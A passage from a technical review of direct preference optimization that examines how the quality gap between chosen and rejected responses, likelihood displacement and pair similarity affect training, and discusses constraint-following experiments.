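Pan and colleagues point out that their formula doesn't require people's preferences to follow the Bradley–Terry model, but the assumption of independent draws has much the same effect. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that independent draws always fit a Bradley–Terry model, with log(p⁺ / p⁻) as the score. Developers can make the draws independent by using one model to write all the chosen responses and another to write all the rejected ones.

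Other ways of building pairs make the chosen and rejected responses depend on each other. In tree search, both responses share a prefix. When a developer pairs the best response in a batch with the worst, a middling response can be chosen in a poor batch and rejected in a good one.

Without independence, there may be no set of scores that fits the data. If A beats B by 3 to 1 and B beats C by 3 to 1, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C by 9 to 1. Judges who prefer A to C by only 3 to 1 still rank the three responses consistently, but no scores can reproduce all three ratios. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates this error, which a larger network can't remove, from the errors caused by a small network or too little data.

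The formula also assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response freely. A neural network can't, because the same parameters produce all of its responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyzes DPO for policies with a limited set of parameters. For these policies, the result is a compromise that weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, whereas in the ideal formula only the odds matter.

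### The coverage theorem

This assumption is especially important in Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem, which concerns good responses missing from the data. According to the theorem, a training step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged because the loss has no term that would raise it. If no pair contains an excellent answer, DPO does not directly make excellent answers more likely.

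A training step makes a response that appears in the data more probable if it wins more often there than the current policy predicts, and less probable if it wins less often. In the example above, A wins 93% of its comparisons with other responses in the large-gap data and 67% in the small-gap data. An untrained policy predicts 50% for both datasets, so A's probability rises in each case.

The proof of the coverage theorem assumes that training can change the log-ratio of each response without affecting the others. In a real network, responses share parameters, so learning to prefer one clear explanation can make other clear explanations more likely, including ones that are not in the data. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned to prefer three bold headings over two then wrote far more than three.

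The theorem isn't exact even for a simple table of probabilities, because the entries must add up to 1. Suppose the data compare only A and C, and training raises A's score and lowers C's by equal amounts until A is 36 times as probable as C. B's probability then falls from 33% to 14%, although B never appeared in a pair. The theorem is useful for describing which responses the loss rewards directly, but it doesn't rule out a language model improving beyond the responses in its data.

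### Does contrast work by improving the chosen response?

Pan and colleagues accept that some contrast is necessary, since the model has little to learn when p⁺ and p⁻ are nearly the same. But they argue that once there is enough contrast, making the rejected responses worse helps little, because it mostly changes p⁻ for responses that are already rare among the chosen ones. The policy will give those responses little probability anyway.

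For example, four responses A, B, C and D, where D is the worst, could have chosen probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05. The rejected responses could be mostly C, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, or mostly D, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. With a uniform reference model and β = 1, A ends up with a probability of 79% in both cases.

Pan and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why sampling more responses per prompt helps. A larger batch widens the gap and also raises the quality of the best response, and they attribute most of the benefit to that higher quality.

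However, their conclusion depends on which rejected responses one compares. In the three-response example, suppose the chosen probabilities stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but the rejected ones change from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. At β = 1, A's final probability is then 54% instead of 84%, although the chosen responses are as good as before. The rejected responses matter a great deal when good responses are often among them.

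Pan and colleagues also argue that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. If the rejected responses come from the reference model and β is 1, then π₀ and p⁻ cancel in the formula, and the policy equals p⁺. At other values of β, the policy differs from p⁺. With chosen probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and a uniform reference model, the policy gives A a probability of 40% at β = 1 and 79% at β = 0.1, so at the lower β it is much better than the chosen responses it learned from.

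Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, go further and study chosen responses that come from the reference model itself, so they are no better than what the model already writes. They ask which rejected responses would then lead DPO to a given target policy, and find that the ideal distribution is

p⁻(y) ∝ π₀(y) · ( π₀(y) / π_target(y) )^β

The rejected side should contain more of the responses that the target policy makes less likely, though only slightly more when β is small. In the three-response example, with β at 0.1 and a target of 80%, 15% and 5%, the ideal rejected probabilities are about 29%, 34% and 38%. The chosen responses are a third of each kind, so the average quality gap is only 0.09 points, yet training on these pairs raises A from 33% to 80% in the ideal limit. In synthetic tests where Won and colleagues knew the target, DPO recovered it. They conclude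 that the rejected responses should reflect the change a developer wants, which may call for a large or a small contrast.

### When DPO becomes imitation

The chosen responses do limit the model if the current policy generates new rejected responses throughout training. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO in this setting is close to SFT on the chosen responses, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model.

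The proof uses the gradient formula. When β is small, every pair has a weight close to 0.5, so the rejected responses contribute roughly the average of ∇log π(y⁻ | x). That average is zero for responses written by the policy itself, because the probabilities always add up to 1. This leaves only the push toward the chosen responses. As the policy improves, its rejected responses get better and the gap shrinks, but Pan and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the model learns mainly from the chosen responses.

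The ratio formula shows where such training ends up. Putting the current policy in place of p⁻ and solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/(1+β)) · p⁺(y)^(1/(1+β))

This is a blend of the reference model and the chosen distribution, and at β = 0.1 it is very close to the latter. With chosen probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, A ends up at 39%, compared with 79% when the rejected responses were a fixed set from the original reference model. Fresh rejected responses stop pushing the policy once it matches the chosen ones, whereas a fixed dataset keeps pushing it away from its starting point.

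### Two weak teachers

Geng and colleagues propose the delta learning hypothesis, which holds that preference training can improve a model even if the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, as long as they are better than the rejected ones in some informative way. To see why this could work, they studied logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input feature a weight.

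Each input is a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the correct label is 0 or 1, depending on which side of a boundary the input is on. A classifier's weights form a vector in d dimensions, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. The angle is 36 degrees for a student with 80% accuracy, and 54 and 72 degrees for teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy.

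For each input, the stronger teacher's label is the chosen response and the weaker teacher's label is the rejected one. The loss is log p(rejected) − log p(chosen), which is simpler than DPO's. The student moves toward the stronger teacher's answer when the teachers disagree, and learns nothing when they agree because the two terms cancel. When the teachers make unrelated mistakes, they disagree on about 44% of inputs, and the stronger teacher is right on only about 61% of those.

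Imitating either teacher would pull the student toward a worse classifier, but preference training moves it, averaged over all inputs, in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's, with both arrows scaled to length 1. Each arrow has a part that points in the correct direction and an error at right angles to it. The correct parts have lengths of 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference still has a correct part of 0.28, even though both teachers are poor.

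The difference also contains the teachers' errors, which could make the student worse. Training can improve the student if

(a⁺ − a⁻)(1 − a₀²) − a₀ ⟨e₀, e⁺ − e⁻⟩ > 0

Here a⁺, a⁻ and a₀ are the correct parts for the stronger teacher, the weaker teacher and the student, and e⁺, e⁻ and e₀ are their errors. Angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is positive when two arrows point in similar directions and zero when they are at right angles. The first term is the useful signal, and it shrinks as the student gets closer to perfect. The second term is harmful when the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does.

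Randomly chosen arrows are almost at right angles to each other when there are many dimensions. For the teachers and student above, the first term is about 0.096. The second term, which can be positive or negative, is typically about 0.013 in size with 2,000 dimensions, but about 0.2 with ten. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. Smaller gaps between teachers require many more dimensions for the same guarantee. For teachers with 66% and 64% accuracy, their formula gives a threshold of about 41,000 dimensions, roughly 25 times the threshold for the original pair.

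The rest of the proof extends this from the average update to training on small random batches. The batch size has to grow with the number of dimensions and the learning rate has to be small, so that random variation can't cancel more than half of the gain.

Training also has to stop at the right time. The average update always points the same way, so the student moves in a straight line. If all the errors are at right angles to one another, accuracy along that line peaks at 80.2%, then falls, eventually to about 57%. The theorem shows that weak teachers can help, but in this example they add only 0.2 percentage points.

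Teachers with 60% and 50% accuracy would give almost the same gain as teachers with 70% and 60%. Pairing the 70% teacher with one at 50% would roughly quadruple the gain, to 0.8 points. Making the rejected side worse therefore helps in this model. In their experiments with language models, however, Geng and colleagues note that the benefit levels off.

### Do the two theories conflict?

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) says that Geng and colleagues' finding contradicts that of Pan and colleagues on whether the chosen responses must come from a stronger model. The ratio formula doesn't require them to. In the worked example, A made up 60% of the chosen responses in the large-gap data, and the policy gave A a probability of 84% at β = 1.

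The formula can also reproduce the case of two weak teachers. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the student answers correctly 80% of the time. The stronger teacher is right 70% of the time and the weaker one 60%, and both make mistakes at random on each attempt. The ratio of the stronger teacher's probability to the weaker's is 0.7 / 0.6 for the right answer and 0.3 / 0.4 for the wrong one. The student's accuracy rises to 86% at β = 1 and to 99.7% at β = 0.1.

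The result changes if each teacher always makes the same mistake on a given question, as in Geng and colleagues' theorem. A policy that learned each question separately would copy the stronger teacher wherever the teachers disagreed and keep its own answer elsewhere. With the classifiers above, this would lower the student's accuracy from 80% to about 73%. The student in the theorem improves because it uses one set of weights for all inputs, so mistakes on different inputs can partly cancel. The two theories therefore differ most in whether learning about one prompt affects the answers to others.

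Both concern the average difference between two sources of responses. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call this the generator-level delta and distinguish it from the difference in quality within a single pair.

When one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, that average difference includes habits that have nothing to do with quality. Curci and colleagues prove that if a habit appears in a share q⁺ of the chosen responses and q⁻ of the rejected ones, guessing the label from the habit alone is correct with probability

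½ + ½ · |q⁺ − q⁻|

If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, bullet points predict the label 70% of the time, and collecting more data doesn't change that. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the ratio formula would multiply the odds of using bullet points by 5.4 at β = 1 and by more than 20 million at β = 0.1. Using many generators helps because their habits partly cancel, unless the better models tend to share a style.

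Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo 2 1B, separately on each kind of data. Its average score on four tests rose by 4.8 points when a judge ranked responses from many generators, and fell by 0.1 when the responses came from a single pair of generators. The two datasets differ in labeling method as well as number of generators, but the researchers also found that adding generators without a judge recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested.

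*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports another failure. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer answers from a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model over those from a 3-billion-parameter one lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several facts. Geng and colleagues' condition allows for such cases, since related models may well share mistakes with each other and with the student, but the paper doesn't establish whether shared mistakes caused the drop.

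## Theory: how similar pairs behave during training

The ratio formula describes where DPO would end up with unlimited data and training. Real training takes a limited number of steps, and the effect of each step depends on how similar the two responses are. A step on a very similar pair can make both responses less probable. If the responses are very different, the model soon learns to tell them apart, and the pair then has little further effect.

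### How the chosen response can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the margin. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With β at 0.1, training could lead to either of these outcomes:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
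| Outcome B | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Outcome B has the lower loss, although the chosen response is half as likely as before and the model now writes something else 80% of the time. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement, defined as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while the loss also falls.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out when a single training step has this effect. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step on the pair,

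change in log π(y⁺ | x) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ )

change in log π(y⁻ | x) ≈ C · ( ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ − ‖g⁻‖² )

Here ‖g‖² is the squared length of a gradient, and C is a positive number that combines the learning rate, β and the pair's weight. The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ measures how much the two gradients overlap. If the squared lengths are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 0, the chosen response gains 4 units and the rejected one loses 9. If the inner product is 5 instead, the chosen response loses 1 unit and the rejected one loses 4, so the margin still grows.

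Both responses can also become more probable if g⁺ is longer than g⁻. Yuan and colleagues found that g⁻ is often longer, and both probabilities fell when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on Reddit summaries.

DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model may not prevent this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, which penalizes drift only on responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, the best policy under the weaker objective cuts every response in the dataset to at most 37% (1/e) of its original probability. Most prompts have only two responses in the dataset, so a better one almost certainly exists outside it.

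### What a shared prefix does

Suppose both responses begin with the same text s and then continue with u⁺ and u⁻. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it splits at the point where the responses diverge:

log π(y⁺ | x) = log π(s | x) + log π(u⁺ | x, s)

log π(y⁻ | x) = log π(s | x) + log π(u⁻ | x, s)

The reference model's log-probabilities split in the same way. The margin subtracts one response's log-ratio from the other's, so the terms for s cancel:

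m = β log( π(u⁺ | x, s) / π₀(u⁺ | x, s) ) − β log( π(u⁻ | x, s) / π₀(u⁻ | x, s) )

This is the margin for an ordinary pair whose prompt is x followed by s. Two 300-token responses that share their first 200 tokens therefore produce the same update as their last 100 tokens would if the shared 200 were part of the prompt. The cancellation is exact at every step of training. The prefix still matters as context, and its probability can drift because the network uses the same parameters for every prediction, but no term in the loss directly raises or lowers it.

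Some variants of DPO divide each response's log-probability by its length, so the shared prefix cancels only if the two responses are the same length. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 50, each prefix token is weighted by 1/100 on the chosen side and 1/50 on the rejected side, so training pushes the prefix's probability down.

The predicted benefit is better credit assignment. The shared opening can't be the reason one response was preferred, so the whole update concerns what the model should write after it. This would fit the small advantage that Kim and colleagues found for tree search at equal quality gaps.

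When the chosen and rejected responses share an opening, one risk is that the model learns nothing about the opening from the pair. If the opening breaks a constraint, both responses break it, and training doesn't correct the mistake. Another risk is displacement. Because the two continuations follow the same text, their gradients may overlap heavily, which is the condition for displacement.

### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

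*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) studied pairs with a small edit distance and found that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen responses. Yuan and colleagues later used the same assumptions to work out what happens to each token.

Two responses may differ by only one word in the middle, as when the chosen response is "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989 after weeks of protest" and the rejected one has 1998 instead. The gradients from the words before the year cancel, and training makes 1989 more probable than it was. The words after the year are also identical, but their gradients don't cancel because they follow different text.

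Pal and colleagues assume that the model predicts this shared ending more confidently after the correct word than after the wrong one. For example, it might give the next token a probability of 0.9 after "1989" and 0.7 after "1998". Training changes the token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the chosen response raises the score by 0.1 and the rejected response lowers it by 0.3. The analysis treats the two contexts as so similar that both changes affect the same prediction, so the score falls by 0.2 overall.

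This lowers the log-probability of each such token by about 0.04, in units of the step size, if there is only one alternative token. If the model initially gave "1989" a probability of 0.6 and "1998" a probability of 0.3, the log-probability of "1989" rises by 0.7. A shared ending of 18 tokens is then enough to make the whole chosen response less probable, because those tokens lose about 0.72 in total.

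Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When the responses were "Positive sentiment" or "Negative sentiment", the chosen response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the label was followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

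A shared ending is therefore more dangerous than a shared opening. Responses from tree search share only their openings, but lightly revised answers, like those D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made, can share text before and after each change.

### Similarity inside the model

Displacement can occur even when the responses have no text in common. Razin and colleagues trained models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, using a single prompt per run. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

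The explanation depends on how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and its score is the inner product of that list and the hidden embedding. A training step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list.

Suppose these lists have two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis. "Yes" is (1, 0), "No" is (−1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, −1). Adding this difference to the hidden embedding changes the score of "Never" by −1.75, "No" by −0.5 and "Yes" by +0.5. The score of "Yes" rises because "Never" is a stronger no than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards "Yes".

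For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at every position. With H⁺ and H⁻ for the two sums, their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

A high score predicts displacement. The formula has the same form as the condition on gradients above, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. Its derivation assumes that training can change each hidden embedding freely and covers only the immediate effect of a training step, so the prediction needed testing on real networks.

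They tested the CHES score on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's scores were, the more the log-probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. When they ranked the pairs by edit distance instead, the ranking didn't predict displacement, and in most groups the chosen responses became more probable.

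This is consistent with the results of Pal and colleagues, because their controlled pairs differed in very few tokens. In ordinary datasets, most pairs probably differ in many words, and edit distance is then a poor measure of how similar two responses are to the model. Two polite refusals can share almost no words and still produce similar hidden embeddings. CHES tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer, so Razin and colleagues use a version that corrects for length when filtering data.

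### Refusals that taught compliance

The most serious case of displacement in Razin and colleagues' paper comes from safety training. They took harmful requests from a test called SORRY-Bench and had Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, each write two responses to every request. A judge model marked which responses were refusals. The researchers ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties, then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

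The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but they refused less often afterward. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on new prompts.

The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of prompts. Training on these pairs made the chosen refusals less probable, and some of the lost probability went to harmful answers. Training separately on pairs of two harmful answers had the same effect.

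This is a strong argument against low-contrast pairs in safety training, but the cause seems to be similarity inside the model rather than the small quality gap. Breaking the ties at random gave similar results, so better labels from the reward model probably would not have helped. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer usually had lower CHES scores.

### Saturation of easy pairs

By contrast, once the model has learned a pair of very different responses, further passes over it change little. The pair's weight, σ(−m), falls to 0.05 when the margin m is 3 and to 0.007 when it is 5.

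A simplified model in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) helps to show how quickly this happens. It represents each response by a list of features, and each step moves the parameters along δ, the difference between the two lists. The growth of the margin per step is then proportional to

σ(−m) · ‖δ‖²

Suppose ‖δ‖² is ten times as large for one pair as for another. When the first pair's margin reaches 2.2, its weight has fallen to 0.10, while the second pair has a margin of only 0.44 and a weight of 0.39.

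The speed depends on how different the two responses are to the model, not directly on the quality gap. But high-contrast pairs often share an obvious difference, such as a complete answer against a broken one, so learning a few of them raises the margin on the rest. The model may soon have little left to learn from a dataset of only such pairs, without having seen finer distinctions. A low β delays this, since at β = 0.1 the two log-ratios must differ by 30 before the margin reaches 3.

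### Does the rejected response dominate the update?

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that the rejected response has too much influence on training. The slope of the loss with respect to each response's probability is proportional to 1 divided by that probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the loss is four times as sensitive to the rejected probability as to the chosen one. In outcome B above, where the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.001, it is 200 times as sensitive.

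This overstates the imbalance. Training changes probabilities only through the model's parameters, and a given change in the parameters moves a rare response's probability by less, which offsets the steeper slope. DPO's gradient gives equal weight to the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses.

There is still an asymmetry, because a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.4 to 1 adds only 0.09 to the margin at β = 0.1, and any further growth has to come from lowering the rejected response's probability. This limit matters most for short responses, since a long response with a log-probability of −60 has much more room to rise.

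Training can widen the margin almost entirely by making rejected responses less probable. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Ye Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about financial filings, using a length-normalized form of DPO with an added imitation term. The falling probabilities of rejected responses accounted for more than 96% of the margin, while the chosen responses stayed about as probable as before.

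### Remedies

An imitation term is the SFT loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a number α and added to the DPO loss. The upward push on the chosen response is then proportional to

β · σ(−m) + α

*Rethinking DPO* points out that α is hard to set. With the common values β = 0.1 and α = 1, DPO contributes 0.05 at the start and less later, so the model mostly imitates the chosen responses. When α is much smaller, the loss behaves almost like plain DPO.

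Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty only when the chosen response becomes less probable than it is under the reference model. *Rethinking DPO* argues that this loss can still approach its minimum solely by making the rejected response less probable. It proposes Bounded DPO, which replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's. This limits how much lowering the policy's probability for that response can reduce the loss.

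Pairs that differ in only a few tokens are a demanding test for these methods. In *PVminerLLM2*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to label passages in patients' messages, using rejected responses with one wrong, missing or extra annotation. They scored the main labels by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds.

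| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | F1 for main labels |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 70.2% |
| SFT, then DPO-Positive | 72.4% |
| SFT, then the new method | 81.4% |

DPO made the model worse, and DPO-Positive recovered only part of the lost performance. The new method gives more weight to the tokens that determine the label and adds an imitation term for the ones the model predicts with low confidence. Fodeh and colleagues found the imitation term to be the most important component, but it isn't responsible for the whole gain, because the method also gives rare labels more weight. The gain over SFT was only 0.6 points for a 70-billion-parameter model.

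On other data, the benefit is less clear. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO on grade-school math, with five runs of each. None of them, including DPO-Positive, scored significantly higher than plain DPO after a correction for the number of comparisons. The highest scorer was ORPO, which builds imitation into its preference loss and scored 4.1 points higher than plain DPO.

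Keeping the chosen responses probable also doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other skills. In Ye Yuan's experiment, accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed, but accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, a task with no examples in the preference data, fell by 30 points. The experiment had no run without the imitation term, so it can't show whether the term reduced the drop.

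Pipano and colleagues changed DPO's penalty instead of adding a term. Their loss, SquaredPO, increases β for a response as its probability falls, so a response at half its original probability has twice the β. They trained Llama 3 8B on Reddit summaries and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the result to the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
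| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first pass became even less probable in each of the next three. SquaredPO prevented most of this decline but was no better than DPO after a single pass, so its main benefit here was protection against training for too long.

Filtering removes the most similar pairs before training. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of their refusal pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. This prevented the fall in refusals and raised the refusal rate more than training on the full dataset with an imitation term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is a drawback, and they leave open whether filtering helps with general instruction following. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*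 (2026) keeps low-margin pairs but trains on them with a separate method.

### When a falling probability is harmless

A fall in the chosen response's probability does no harm if the probability goes to equally good responses. Most open-ended requests have a huge number of good answers, and each exact wording is extremely unlikely to begin with. A model that becomes less likely to write one particular apology email can still write other good ones. But few answers to a math problem are correct, so Razin and colleagues expect almost any displacement to do harm there.

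Whether the chosen responses should become more probable also depends on their source. A developer usually wants this for expert demonstrations or responses from a much stronger model. If the chosen responses are merely the better of two samples from the model itself, they may be less probable under the ideal policy.

Won and colleagues argue that displacement can even be part of useful learning. They divide each response's target probability by its original probability and examine how widely the gains are spread. When a few responses gain the most, the policy becomes more concentrated, which they associate with questions that test knowledge. When many responses gain, the policy spreads out and its previously typical responses become less probable, a pattern they associate with general instruction following.

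The fall in probability is also different from a ranking error. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* reports that most preference-trained models give the better response the higher probability in fewer than 60% of pairs. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the chosen response often stayed more probable than the rejected one while both fell. A developer can't tell from either measure what the model writes instead, and has to sample new responses and check them.

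## Experiments with instructions that code can check

Whether larger quality gaps help in practice depends on the amount of data and the length of training, so theory alone doesn't settle it. Kim and colleagues tested this on instructions that code can check, so their data contain few of the labeling errors that can make small gaps look worse than they are. They posted the study in December 2024 and published it in April 2025.

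Pairs with large gaps produced better models than the same number of pairs with small gaps. Mixing gap sizes, sharing a prefix and using easier prompts had smaller effects, and some of these could be due to chance, because the study doesn't report repeated training runs.

### Prompts, training and tests

The team defined 23 types of constraint and wrote code to check each one. Some limit the length of words or sentences. Others require alliteration, a fixed number of parentheses or a closing summary.

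They then had Llama 3.1 70B Instruct remove the constraints from existing prompts and write new prompts in the same style. After discarding near-duplicates, they randomly picked four, five or six compatible constraints for each prompt and had the model write them into it. This gave about 16,000 prompts for each number of constraints, or roughly 48,000 in total.

They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one pass of DPO over each dataset, in batches of 32 pairs. They tested it on IFEval, whose prompts have at most three constraints, and on three harder sets of about 500 prompts each, with four, five and six constraints per prompt. All four tests use IFEval's constraint types, which differ from the 23 in the training data, so a model has to get better at following constraints in general to score well.

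The scores below are the percentage of the model's responses that met every constraint in the prompt.

### Preference pairs and imitation

Kim and colleagues first checked that the model learned more from preference pairs than from imitation. Each prompt had four constraints. The chosen response met all four, and the rejected response met one, two or three. For comparison, they ran SFT on the chosen responses alone, with three passes through the data.

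| Training | IFEval | Four constraints | Five constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.71 | 27.77 | 14.15 | 7.34 |
| SFT on chosen responses | 74.77 | 28.17 | 15.10 | 7.10 |
| DPO on pairs | 78.70 | 36.68 | 20.20 | 13.57 |

SFT raised the IFEval score by three points but barely changed the results on the harder tests. DPO improved the results on all four tests and almost doubled the score on six-constraint prompts. The model had written the chosen responses itself, so it had little to learn from imitating them. It seems to have learned mostly from comparing them with the rejected ones.

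### Larger gaps gave higher scores

To isolate the effect of the gap, Kim and colleagues kept the numbers of pairs and distinct prompts the same for each sampling method and each number of constraints. In the table below, 4:1 means that the chosen response meets four constraints and the rejected response meets one. The last two columns give IFEval scores.

| Constraints per training prompt | Pairs | Gap | Rejection sampling | Tree search |
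|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3:0 | 3 | 79.04 | 78.30 |
| 4 | 3:1 | 2 | 78.66 | 77.58 |
| 4 | 3:2 | 1 | 74.60 | 75.05 |
| 4 | 4:1 | 3 | 79.24 | 79.48 |
| 4 | 4:2 | 2 | 77.44 | 77.76 |
| 4 | 4:3 | 1 | 74.09 | 75.65 |
| 5 | 4:1 | 3 | 76.56 | 76.71 |
| 5 | 4:2 | 2 | 74.57 | 75.23 |
| 5 | 4:3 | 1 | 72.80 | 74.23 |
| 5 | 5:2 | 3 | 76.32 | 76.59 |
| 5 | 5:3 | 2 | 74.13 | 76.14 |
| 5 | 5:4 | 1 | 72.40 | 74.06 |

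In the first three rows, the rejected response improves from meeting no constraints to meeting two, and the rejection sampling score falls from 79.04 to 78.66 to 74.60. The score falls at every step in all eight such series in the table. If the gap had no effect and the order within each series were random, the chance of this would be less than one in a million, so the overall trend is convincing even without repeated runs.

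The smallest gap also scored lowest on the harder tests, in every series. The advantage of a gap of three over a gap of two is less clear. The gap of three did better in every comparison for models trained on five-constraint prompts, but the gap of two did better in five of 12 comparisons for models trained on four-constraint prompts.

Even the weakest dataset raised the model's IFEval score slightly, from 71.71 to 72.40, and scores on the harder tests also improved. The small gaps between chosen and rejected responses made training less effective but didn't cause the kind of damage that Razin and colleagues saw when they trained models on pairs of refusals.

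Pairs with the same gap gave similar results even when the quality of their responses differed. On four-constraint prompts, 3:0 and 4:1 pairs from rejection sampling scored 79.04 and 79.24. Across all 12 such comparisons in the table, the average difference was 0.5 points, and the pairs with better responses scored higher in only five.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the gap matters more than the absolute scores, provided the chosen responses are reasonably good. In their data, widening the gap by one constraint added an average of 1.8 points, whether the chosen response met one more or the rejected response met one fewer. This doesn't support Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen responses matter more, but it is a narrow test, because no chosen response failed more than one constraint.

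### Why small gaps did worse

One possible cause is the conflict that Huang and colleagues describe, in which the chosen response fails a constraint that the rejected one meets. On four-constraint prompts, this never happens in 4:3 pairs, but it happens in about half of 3:2 pairs if the constraints are equally hard. Yet with rejection sampling, models trained on 4:3 pairs scored 74.09 and those trained on 3:2 pairs scored 74.60, so conflicts probably explain little of the disadvantage.

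Conflicts between checks may matter more elsewhere. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, argue that one response should rank above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. On short programming problems, switching to this rule from ranking by the share of checks passed raised the share of fully correct programs from 42.0% to 44.7% for a small model, and from 67.4% to 67.9% for a larger one. Scores under the share-of-checks rule had a standard deviation of about two points over three training runs, so the larger model's gain could easily be chance.

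A simpler explanation is that a pair with a gap of three contains about three times as much information about constraints as a pair with a gap of one. The average gains over the untrained model fit this fairly well. On five-constraint prompts, gaps of one, two and three added 1.7, 3.3 and 4.8 points on IFEval. On four-constraint prompts, they added 3.1, 6.2 and 7.3 points, so the benefit began to level off at a gap of three.

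If this is right, comparing equal numbers of pairs favors pairs with large gaps. Pairs with small gaps are usually easier to find, and using more of them could make up for some of the difference.

### More data may compensate for smaller gaps

Kim and colleagues' other results offer indirect evidence for this. Their comparison of rejection sampling with tree search includes all 24 combinations from the table above. Four have identical scores there, and the other 20 score higher, by up to 3.9 points.

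A larger training set in this comparison is a more likely reason than random variation between runs, which would have raised some scores and lowered others. This comparison needed equal numbers of pairs only for the two sampling methods, whereas the comparison of gaps also needed equal numbers for every gap. The four identical results are for 4:1 pairs on four-constraint prompts and 5:2 pairs on five-constraint prompts. These pairs combine a perfect response with a poor one, so they may have been the scarcest and limited how many pairs could be used for the other gaps. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't report the sizes of its training sets.

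The next table averages the IFEval scores for each gap in the two comparisons.

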